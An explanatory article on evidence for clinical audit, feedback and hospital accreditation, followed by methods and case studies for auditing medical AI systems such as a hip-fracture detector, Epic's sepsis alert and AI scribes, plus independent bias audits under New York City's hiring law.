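Staff compare the result with their target, say 95%, and show it to the people who can act on it. Then they make a change, such as putting the anaesthetist in charge of the antibiotic, and measure again a few months later. If 40 of the next 50 patients get the drug in time, compliance has apparently risen from 70% to 80%. But chance alone could easily produce that difference, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27.

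Even a convincing rise would not show that the new rule caused it, because an ordinary audit has no comparison group. Researchers would add one to establish the cause.

Inspection differs from audit mainly in who is in charge. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) defines inspection as a process in which an outside body starts and controls the review and judges the hospital against a standard developed elsewhere. Clinicians, by contrast, often set the standards for their own audits. Inspectors also tend to examine much more of the organisation, and some can impose sanctions. Voluntary inspection misses the hospitals least willing to be inspected.

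### Where audits go wrong

A ward may choose a standard because the data are easy to get. Computers can extract thousands of prescriptions overnight, but the records often lack the detail needed to judge whether a prescription was right for that patient. Ivers and Foy give the example of opioids, which doctors generally overprescribe, even though they undertreat the severe pain of patients with sickle cell disease. An audit that simply encourages doctors to prescribe fewer opioids could make those patients worse off.

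Many audits stop after the measurement. Ivers and Foy write that established programmes work hard to get accurate data, but sometimes give less attention to the rest of the audit cycle. An analysis of the UK's national audits found that they could do more to send feedback to the right people, make it simpler and recommend specific actions. A hospital that receives a long, accurate report with no recommendations may well file it without acting on it.

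Feedback also does little for people who lack the means to act on it. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* describes a project that gave institutions their own audit results alongside benchmarks. The measures with the most room for improvement, such as whether patients had a written follow-up plan, did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that a therapist cannot organise follow-up across several services without support from managers.

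A trial in eight Kenyan district hospitals suggests how much practical help can add to written feedback. One group of hospitals received written feedback, guidelines, lectures and aids such as dosing charts. The other also had face-to-face feedback, supervision and a local facilitator. After 18 months, 67% of severely dehydrated children in the second group had adequate prescriptions for intravenous fluids, compared with 41% in the first.

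Sykes, Rosenberg-Yunger and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions*, examined 104 trials that offered help with responding to feedback. The help varied widely in kind and lasted from 15 minutes to 30 hours. Only 46 of the programmes described how anyone explored the reasons for poor performance, though others may have done so without reporting it. Sykes and colleagues want future work to address factors outside the individual's control, such as protected time and clinic space.

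Finally, people can improve the measure without improving the care. If managers watch the antibiotic figures closely, staff may start recording every dose as given 30 minutes before the operation, whatever the actual time. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which feedback led endoscopists to game their figures to appear to meet targets. Auditors could look for such side effects by also tracking something that might get worse, but they rarely do.

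Clinicians who receive poor audit results commonly respond that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate or that they don't know how to do better. These responses may be excuses, but they may also be true. Audit data often cannot fully account for how ill a doctor's patients were, so a doctor who takes on the hardest cases can look worse than a less skilled colleague.

### What the trials found

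Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, updated its review of audit and feedback in 2025. *Audit and feedback*, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, included 292 randomised trials. It was republished in 2026 with the same figures, and its evidence runs only to June 2020, according to Cochrane's page for the review. Most of the trials gave feedback to doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing (47% of studies) and ordering tests (35%).

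The main analysis covered 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received the recommended drug, from 177 studies that compared audit and feedback with a control group. The median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6, so at least a quarter of the outcomes did not improve. The weighted mean gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.2.

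The mean is more than twice the median partly because a few large successes pull it up. Suppose five trials of equal size produced gains of 0, 0, 3, 8 and 20 points. The median is 3, but the mean is 6.2. Very large gains do occur. In 25 rural Chinese hospitals, a programme that included peer review of doctors' prescribing reduced antibiotic use in children with colds and similar infections by an estimated 29 points. (It also trained the doctors and educated parents, so feedback cannot take all the credit.)

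The median and the mean also weight the evidence differently. The median gives every outcome equal weight, so a trial that measured many practices can count many times. The mean adjusts for several outcomes coming from one trial and gives larger trials more weight. A hospital planning an ordinary audit would be wise to expect an effect closer to 3 points than to 6, while a health ministry planning hundreds of audits may care more about the mean.

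Neither figure measures the effect of feedback alone, because 56% of the study arms also included education and 15% included reminders. Programmes with more such additions had larger effects. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, and 39% of the studies were at high risk of bias.

According to Ivers and Foy, the estimated average effect of audit and feedback had settled by 2003, after 30 trials. Another 50 trials might not change it much. Researchers have since turned to studying which kinds of feedback work best.

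Effects were larger when doctors saw their own figures instead of their team's, and when they were compared with top performers or a benchmark. Effects were also larger when a local colleague whom the doctors already knew was involved, when the feedback was interactive, and when it came with help and a plan of action. Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers made no significant difference, perhaps because many could see they were already above it.

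Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. This may not mean that repetition does harm, because these patterns come from comparing different trials, and researchers may have planned repeated feedback for habits that were harder to change. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support fewer features. They favour comparison with peers over no comparison, and designs that help doctors find the most important problems and act on them.

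### Working through the odds ratio

Ivers and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.47, with a 95% interval of 1.31 to 1.64. The odds of compliance are the share of patients who receive the recommended care divided by the share who do not. If a ward complies for 60% of its patients, the calculation is:

odds before = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

odds after = 1.5 × 1.47 ≈ 2.2

compliance after = 2.2 ÷ (1 + 2.2) ≈ 69%

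The same odds ratio produces different gains at different starting points:

| Compliance before | Odds before | Odds after | Compliance after | Patients missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 39% | From 70 to 61 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 69% | From 40 to 31 |
| 90% | 9 | 13.2 | 93% | From 10 to 7 |

A ward that starts at 90% gains only 3 points, but the number of patients it misses falls by 30%, compared with 22% for the ward that starts at 60%. Whether the gain is worth the auditors' time depends on what happens to the patients a ward misses. The table applies the average odds ratio to every ward, but the effect varies widely between real wards.

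Most wards could not detect an effect of this size on their own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 69%, a ward would need about 450 patients in each audit round. With 50 patients, random variation would often hide the effect of a change that worked or make an ineffective change look like an improvement.

A smaller body of evidence on low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little good, shows more clearly how much results vary. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of audit and feedback and found an odds ratio of 0.82, so low-value care became slightly less common on average. But the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the effect of a new programme, ran from 0.48 to 1.40. A new programme could roughly halve the odds of low-value care or raise them by 40%.

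### Better practice, less harm and undiscovered hazards

The trials in the Cochrane review measured whether professionals did more of what researchers had already decided was right, not whether auditors can discover that a system is unsafe. If a ward's antibiotics had lost their strength in a faulty refrigerator, an audit of when patients received them could still show 95% compliance. The 6.2 points are evidence that feedback can change what doctors do, but they cannot be used to estimate how many hidden faults an audit would find in a hospital or in software.

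More compliance does not guarantee less harm either. In a trial with 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, a package of feedback, education and computerised support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The same approach had no effect on more complicated goals such as diabetes control, which, unlike prescribing, also depend on what patients do.

Some trials have measured harm directly. Researchers in France randomly assigned 40 surgical departments either to usual care or to regular feedback on their patients' outcomes. The feedback used control charts, which plot outcomes over time so that a team can see when outcomes are getting worse. Trained champions in each department that received the charts also led team meetings and drew up an improvement plan. The risk of a major harm event fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the other departments. Deaths and intensive care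 stays were also less common.

This is much stronger evidence than the fall in reported violence at the Welsh psychiatric hospital, because the French researchers had a comparison group. The surgeons also did not need to know in advance which step was going wrong, because a rising line on the chart prompted them to look for the cause. But control charts need many similar patients and an outcome that appears fairly soon, so they suit digestive surgery better than missed diagnoses.

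### What outside inspection adds

In hospital accreditation, an outside professional agency checks whether a hospital meets its standards. Flodgren and colleagues looked for controlled studies of accreditation and other inspections. They screened 3,941 records, found two studies that qualified, and rated the certainty of the evidence from both as very low.

In a randomised trial of 20 public hospitals in South Africa, facilitators from the national accreditation council helped half of the hospitals to assess themselves and improve, and surveyors then inspected them. After about two years, these hospitals' average compliance with the council's standards had risen from 48% to 78%, while the average for the others stayed at 43%. Only one of the nine hospitals that completed the programme won accreditation.

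An independent team also measured eight indicators of quality, such as patients' satisfaction and the completeness of medical records. The median effect was only 2.4 points, and the inspected hospitals did clearly better on only one indicator. The hospitals seem to have mostly got better at meeting the checklist. But the independent team took its first measurements more than seven months after the council's first survey, so it may have missed some early improvement, and its two rounds were only about nine months apart. The researchers had also dropped four indicators after the first round, including wound infections and deaths among newborns, so the trial shows little about whether patients came to less harm.

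The second study examined inspections of infection control at every acute hospital trust in England. Inspectors could issue an improvement notice, which remained in force until the trust fixed the problem. Flodgren and colleagues estimated that three months after the programme began, there were 100 fewer infections per quarter with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. After two years, the estimate was 70 more. The intervals around both estimates include zero. Infections were already falling before the programme, and the health service was trying other remedies at the same time.

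Trusts also knew that inspectors would come within three months. Some may have improved before the inspectors arrived, an effect that *Inspecting teams’ and organisations’ expectations regarding external inspections in health care* calls "anticipatory". Comparing infections before and after each visit would then understate the effect of the threat of inspection. Lasting improvement would also be hard to distinguish from temporary changes made for the inspectors.

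Larger studies have compared hospitals as they are, without randomisation. Lam, Figueroa and Feyman (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, and their colleagues used the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed instead:

| | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
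|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating (stars) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The difference of 0.4 percentage points for medical patients did not meet the strict significance threshold they had set in advance, but its 95% interval, from 0.1 to 0.8 points, is compatible with a benefit. If accreditation caused the whole difference, it would prevent four deaths per 1,000 patients, an effect that would matter to most hospitals.

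There is reason to doubt that it did. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to be accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest American accreditor, according to KFF Health News' *Benefit Of Multimillion-Dollar Industry That Accredits Hospitals Called Into Question In Study*, and these hospitals might be expected to do better anyway. Both groups in the study also had outside reviewers, so the results bear on whether private accreditation is better than a state survey, but cannot show what would happen to hospitals that nobody inspected.

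In defence of accreditation, Pellegrini (2019) reports in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, and only four were negative. But a count of articles gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier search that found 56 articles, the vast majority of which had surveyed people about their perceptions of accreditation. Pellegrini also argues that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but the South African trial suggests that a hospital can do well on those outcomes without being safer overall.

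More recent studies have more often measured patients' outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 such studies, of which 15 reported positive effects, five reported no positive effect and none reported overall harm. The comparative studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality concerned only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's national programme. In Denmark, patients were less likely to die within 30 days in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in those that did not, although *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports no difference in their risk of readmission. Good managers could produce both high compliance and low mortality, so the Danish result doesn't show that the inspections saved lives.

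*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared the same South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation, which removes many of the fixed differences between hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke were lower after accreditation, and the hospitals' staffing and patients had not changed significantly. But treatment for both conditions may have improved everywhere over those years, and this comparison cannot separate that improvement from the effect of accreditation.

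Some American researchers now compare accreditors with one another. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared the Joint Commission with a rival, DNV, on 24 measures at 1,043 large hospitals. Such comparisons may help a hospital choose an accreditor, but they cannot show what accreditation adds, because every hospital in them is accredited. Hospitals also pay their accreditors, so an accreditor that fails too many hospitals could lose customers to a more lenient one. A company that audits AI systems for their developers would have the same incentive to be lenient.

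An outside body can also check a sample of a hospital's own audits, which takes less work than repeating them all. *A WHO-HPH operational program versus usual routines for implementing clinical health promotion* reports a randomised trial of World Health Organization standards for health promotion. Hospital departments in the programme reached 95% compliance, compared with 80% in the control group. Because departments had audited their own records, outside auditors re-examined a sample from the programme's departments and found no significant difference from the internal results. However, they checked 64 records, against 850 in the internal audits, so they could have missed a modest exaggeration of compliance.

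## How to audit a medical AI system

Clinical auditors measure care against a standard set in advance. Auditors of an AI system also have to look for failures nobody has thought of, because the system can outperform doctors on average and still get a case wrong that any doctor would get right. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding such failures.

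The procedure builds on a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published in 2020 to help organisations check whether the AI they build follows their own principles. This internal audit framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and data, testing, and reflection. Liu and colleagues adapted these stages to medicine, for hospitals as well as developers. Their main example is an audit of software that detects hip fractures on x-rays, reported in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022).

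Auditors mainly look for failure modes, meaning errors that recur under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the system reached it for a bad reason. For example, a skin cancer program may have learned to recognise the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. It will be right about those patients, but it may fail on patients whose moles are unmarked.

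### Listing and ranking what could go wrong

In the scoping stage, auditors write down the system's intended use and benefits. The hip-fracture detector is meant to find fractures so that staff can admit the patient to an orthopaedic team, and its intended benefits include faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as hospitals do with operations on the wrong limb.

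Next, the auditors map the system and the care around it. For an AI scribe, they follow the patient's words from the microphone to the transcript, the draft note, the clinician's check and the next doctor who reads the note. At each step, they list what could fail and how that would affect the patient. Engineers call this method failure modes and effects analysis.

Auditors then score each possible failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect in time. They combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number. With illustrative scores from 1 to 4, part of the list for an AI scribe might look like this:

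| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a drug allergy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Records the wrong dose | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Repeats a sentence | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The omitted allergy comes first because nothing in the note would alert the clinician to it. The hip-fracture audit used only severity and frequency because staff could not easily detect most of the possible failures, so the detectability score would have been much the same for all of them.

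Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety, and they advise against setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. The scores are subjective, so two teams may rank the same failures differently. Multiplying the scores can also give a rare catastrophe (4 × 1) the same number as a frequent nuisance (1 × 4), which is a reason to review the most severe failures separately.

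Auditors also need evidence, such as test results, a description of the data, a model card and, most importantly, cases with known correct answers. The training data matter less, because a system can get nearly all its training cases right and still fail on new ones. Developers rarely let outsiders see the code, but auditors can learn most of what they need by submitting new cases and examining the answers.

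Missing background information is often a bigger obstacle. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, point out that auditors cannot check whether a system works equally well on different scanners if nobody recorded which scanner took each image. The hip-fracture researchers had no such record, nor any information on patients' race or ethnicity.

### Three kinds of test

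In exploratory error analysis, an expert reviews the system's known mistakes, looking for shared features and for surprising mistakes. It helps to compare the mistakes with cases the system got right. If an AI scribe's errors all come from visits where two people talked at once, the auditor has found a likely failure mode.

Subgroup testing measures performance separately in different kinds of patient or data. Liu and colleagues describe a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest x-rays that had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with chest drains and 0.77 for those without. AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the system was partly recognising patients already diagnosed, and it was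 worse at finding those who still needed a diagnosis.

No one could see this until someone had labeled which x-rays showed a drain. The risk ranking helps auditors decide which labels are worth the effort. They also need to treat poor subgroup results as leads to follow up, because subgroups are often small and some will look bad by chance. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

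In adversarial testing, auditors change the input or choose cases they expect to be difficult. Researchers used this approach to show that the left and right markers on a chest x-ray, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead a COVID-19 detector. An auditor could test an AI scribe by replaying a consultation with added background noise, or by having the patient name a drug and then correct himself.

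### Acting on the results

A developer can retrain the system on more of the cases it gets wrong, change the score at which it raises an alarm, or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot alter the software, but it can require extra staff checks, exclude some patients or stop using the system. Excluding patients prevents errors only if staff can identify them beforehand, and it may leave them with worse care than other patients.

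Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals agree in advance on a level of performance below which they will switch the system off. Otherwise, staff who have come to rely on it may find reasons to keep it running. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to report errors to regulators even if a local safeguard prevented harm, since another hospital may not have that safeguard. The audit ends with a report and a plan for the next audit.

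### A hip-fracture detector that beat radiologists

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues developed their hip fracture detector with 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and tested it on another 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips, which was better than any doctor in the study.

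The detector made ten errors in the 400 images, nine missed fractures and one false alarm. A radiologist reviewed each error and noticed that bones deformed by other conditions, such as Paget's disease, kept appearing. The team then searched all 400 images for abnormal bones and joints and found six cases. The detector got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. With only six cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 88%, so the audit could not measure the size of the danger it identified. The researchers recommended more monitoring, and excluding such patients if further cases confirmed the problem.

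The detector also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would find obvious. Subgroup testing had not revealed this weakness, as the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the missed fracture belonged to one of these groups, the detector must have scored it higher than nearly all the healthy hips but still below the alarm threshold.

The threshold caused a larger problem when the researchers tested the detector on 81 images from Stanford University. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.980, because fractures still generally scored higher than healthy hips. But fractures scored lower than in Adelaide, and at the preset threshold of 0.62 the detector missed 10 of 40, so its sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) fell to 75% (95% interval about 60% to 86%). Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored sensitivity to about 97%, but with false alarms in 5 of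 the 41 healthy hips. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so a hospital would have to test it on new images.

In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said that the risks "were only detected via audit". This is true of the obvious fracture and the abnormal bones, but external validation (testing a system on data from somewhere else) revealed the threshold problem. External validation is more familiar than auditing, although only about a third of comparable studies include it.

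The team had also excluded every hip with a metal implant, which removed 18,981 of the 69,344 otherwise suitable images. A hospital that read only the headline result might not realise that the detector cannot assess these patients.

### Epic's sepsis alert, before and after an update

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released an alert that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

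Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. The alert also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so the alert may come too late to help.

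In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed these criticisms and that hospitals could adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The old version ran silently alongside it, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

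The comparison may overstate the new version's performance, because staff saw its alerts and could respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

The hospitals needed different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, from a score of 14 at one to 37 at another. As with the hip-fracture detector, a threshold that works in one hospital can't just be copied to another. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the new version cannot give them a reliable score. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If these count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

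Results also depend on what the auditor counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version of a sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital administrator comparing products might look at the per-stay figure, although the per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse responding to alerts would notice.

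By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. This was four years after researchers had published evidence that the alert performed poorly, and three years after a better version appeared.

### Recent audits of AI scribes

Auditors of AI scribes have to decide what counts as an error, since a note can be written acceptably in many ways. Four recent sources define errors differently: *Quality of Clinical Notes*, which reports a review of draft notes that the University of California, Davis ran in its clinics; the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026); *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*; and *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested a scribe that also uses video.

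| Source | Sample | Method of judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 356 draft notes from real visits | Physicians rated notes from their own visits | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, a potentially serious error in 5.3% |
| Office of the Auditor General of Ontario | Notes by 20 approved products from two simulated recordings | Medical evaluators assessed each note against the recordings | 12 products recorded the wrong drug, 9 made something up, 17 missed mental health details at least once |
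| *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* | 20 interpreter errors in simulated visits, two products | Coders agreed on 39 of 40 judgements | 55% and 60% of the errors reached the notes |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | 2,160 items in simulated medication histories | Comparison with a human's record | 2% of items wrong |

These percentages cannot be compared with one another because they are shares of different things, namely notes, products, interpreter errors and individual items. A scribe that gets 2% of items wrong may make errors in far more than 2% of notes, since one note contains many items.

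The 5.3% at UC Davis represents 19 notes, with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 8.2%. If the sample was representative, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error, with a range of about 260 to 620. Examples included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not recommended, and a statement that wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. These errors were in the drafts before physicians corrected them.

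However, the sample may not have been representative, because the physicians were volunteers and most reviewed fewer than the 20 notes the project had requested. Each physician also scored severity without a second reviewer. One gave the highest severity score to a note that left out a discussion of a CT scan, and a colleague might have scored it lower. The researchers suggest having several reviewers assess the same notes against recordings in future.

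High agreement between two reviewers can be misleading when errors are rare. If each flags 5% of notes at random, they will still agree on about 90% of notes, because both leave most notes unflagged. In the interpreter study, more than half of the errors reached the notes, so coders judging at random would have agreed only about half the time. The coders agreed on 39 of 40, which is good evidence that they were applying the same standard.

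That study also found errors that an ordinary audit could miss. If an interpreter leaves out part of what a patient said, a scribe that accurately records the interpreter's words will produce a wrong note, and an auditor who understands only English would probably pass it. Of ten errors in interpreting what patients said, eight reached one product's notes and all ten reached the other's.

Ontario's auditor general examined how officials had used evaluations from the province's own purchasing process. All 20 approved products had made errors. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A product needed 371 points for approval, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed.

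Suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, so the test may understate the errors. On the other hand, all the products processed the same two recordings, so the 12 wrong drugs could reflect one name that was unusually hard to hear. The results don't show how often these products make mistakes in ordinary use.

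Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, so the findings are more recent than Falk suggests. His broader point is fair, so the province needs to test the newer versions too, because doctors cannot tell from an old audit whether the errors have been fixed.

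Auditors who rate the overall quality of notes may overlook accuracy. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe for the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6), mostly because they were more thorough and better organised. They scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83), though with 18 pairs that difference could easily be chance. Auditors should still report serious errors separately, because good organisation doesn't make up for an error such as a wrong drug.

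### How many notes an auditor has to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious error. If the true share of notes with a serious error is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of notes checked. If the scribe goes on to write a million notes, the audit is compatible with as many as 10,000 serious errors. It is also compatible with none. Narrowing the range takes far more checking:

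| Notes checked, with no serious error found | Upper 95% bound | Serious errors that bound allows in a million notes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

This calculation assumes that the reviewers spot every serious error. If they spot only half, the bound for 300 notes doubles to 2%. If they spot a quarter, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages in the simulations Ratwani described, it rises to 4%. The notes must also be a random sample of the scribe's work, since 300 notes from one English-speaking clinic are little evidence of how it performs at a clinic that relies on interpreters. The same calculation applies to language models that summarise patients' records or draft replies to their messages.

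An auditor who mainly wants to find failures can choose difficult cases, such as interpreted visits or patients with long medication lists. Notes that nobody edited are another good target. At UC Davis, physicians changed nothing in 143 of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided editing data, so any error in those drafts went into the record. The auditor will find more problems per hour this way, but the sample's error rate will not apply to all notes.

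### Repeat audits and AI graders

An audit covers one version of a system in one setting, so a hospital needs a new audit when the supplier replaces the model in its AI scribe. Oala and colleagues expected faster software updates to require more frequent audits.

To compare two versions using fresh samples, a hospital would need to check about 2,300 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2% of notes. It would be less work to keep a set of recordings, including some that caused trouble before, and run them through both versions. Reviewers could then concentrate on the differences between the notes. This test would show whether old failures had returned, but it could miss new ones that the recordings don't trigger, so the hospital would still have to sample recent notes.

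The UC Davis researchers worry that the need for human reviewers could prevent long-term monitoring, even though filling in their form took a median of only 38 seconds. One alternative is to have another AI system grade the notes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 notes contain a serious error, and the grader catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the good notes:

real errors flagged = 100 × 0.80 = 80

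good notes flagged = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

The grader flags 278 notes, or 2.8%, nearly three times the true error rate. It could still be very useful, because clinicians who read only those 278 notes would find 80 of the 100 errors. To estimate the error rate, the hospital would have to correct for the grader's own mistakes:

error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

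error rate = (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01

The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the same 278 flags would imply an error rate of about 1.6%, and if it were 2.5%, about 0.4%. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged notes to measure the grader's accuracy, and repeat the check whenever the scribe or the grader changes. A grader built on the same model as the scribe may also miss the same errors. A grader given only the transcript cannot detect where the software transcribed the patient's words incorrectly.

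### Whether audits have made patients safer

None of the audits described here measured whether harm to patients fell. The sepsis alert offers the best evidence of change, because Epic, its supplier, addressed published criticisms and the next version was more accurate. Epic might have improved the alert anyway, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study of the new version to measure deaths or other outcomes.

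Researchers could test whether audits reduce errors and harm by randomly assigning hospitals that use the same AI scribe either to regular audits with feedback or to their usual checks. Independent reviewers who don't know which hospitals were audited would then check signed notes for errors and medical records for harm. Serious harm from a faulty note is probably rare, so the trial would need many hospitals to detect a difference in harm, but fewer to detect a difference in errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised trial of their hip-fracture detector, but that would test whether the detector helps patients, not whether auditing it does.

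## Independent and legally required audits of AI

A hospital that audits its own AI scribe usually wants to know how often the notes are wrong. A company that sells an AI product, or uses one to turn down job applicants, may care more about getting a good result. Some laws and agreements therefore call for an outside auditor, but an outsider is not always independent. Six questions help to judge how far to rely on such an audit:

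| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor? | An auditor may go easy on a client whose fees it needs |
| Who chooses the auditor? | A company can look for a lenient one |
| What access does the auditor get? | Nobody can report a problem in records they never saw |
| What standard applies? | Without one, an auditor can pass almost anything |
| Who sees the result? | A company can bury a report that only it receives |
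| What follows a failure? | If nothing does, the company has less reason to fix the problem |

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores applicants, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

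The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = (40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

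Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

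Employers and software vendors commission the audits themselves. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules fix the main calculation but leave the auditor to decide much else, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

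Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and few have published an audit. Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for a 2024 study and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report says that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants.

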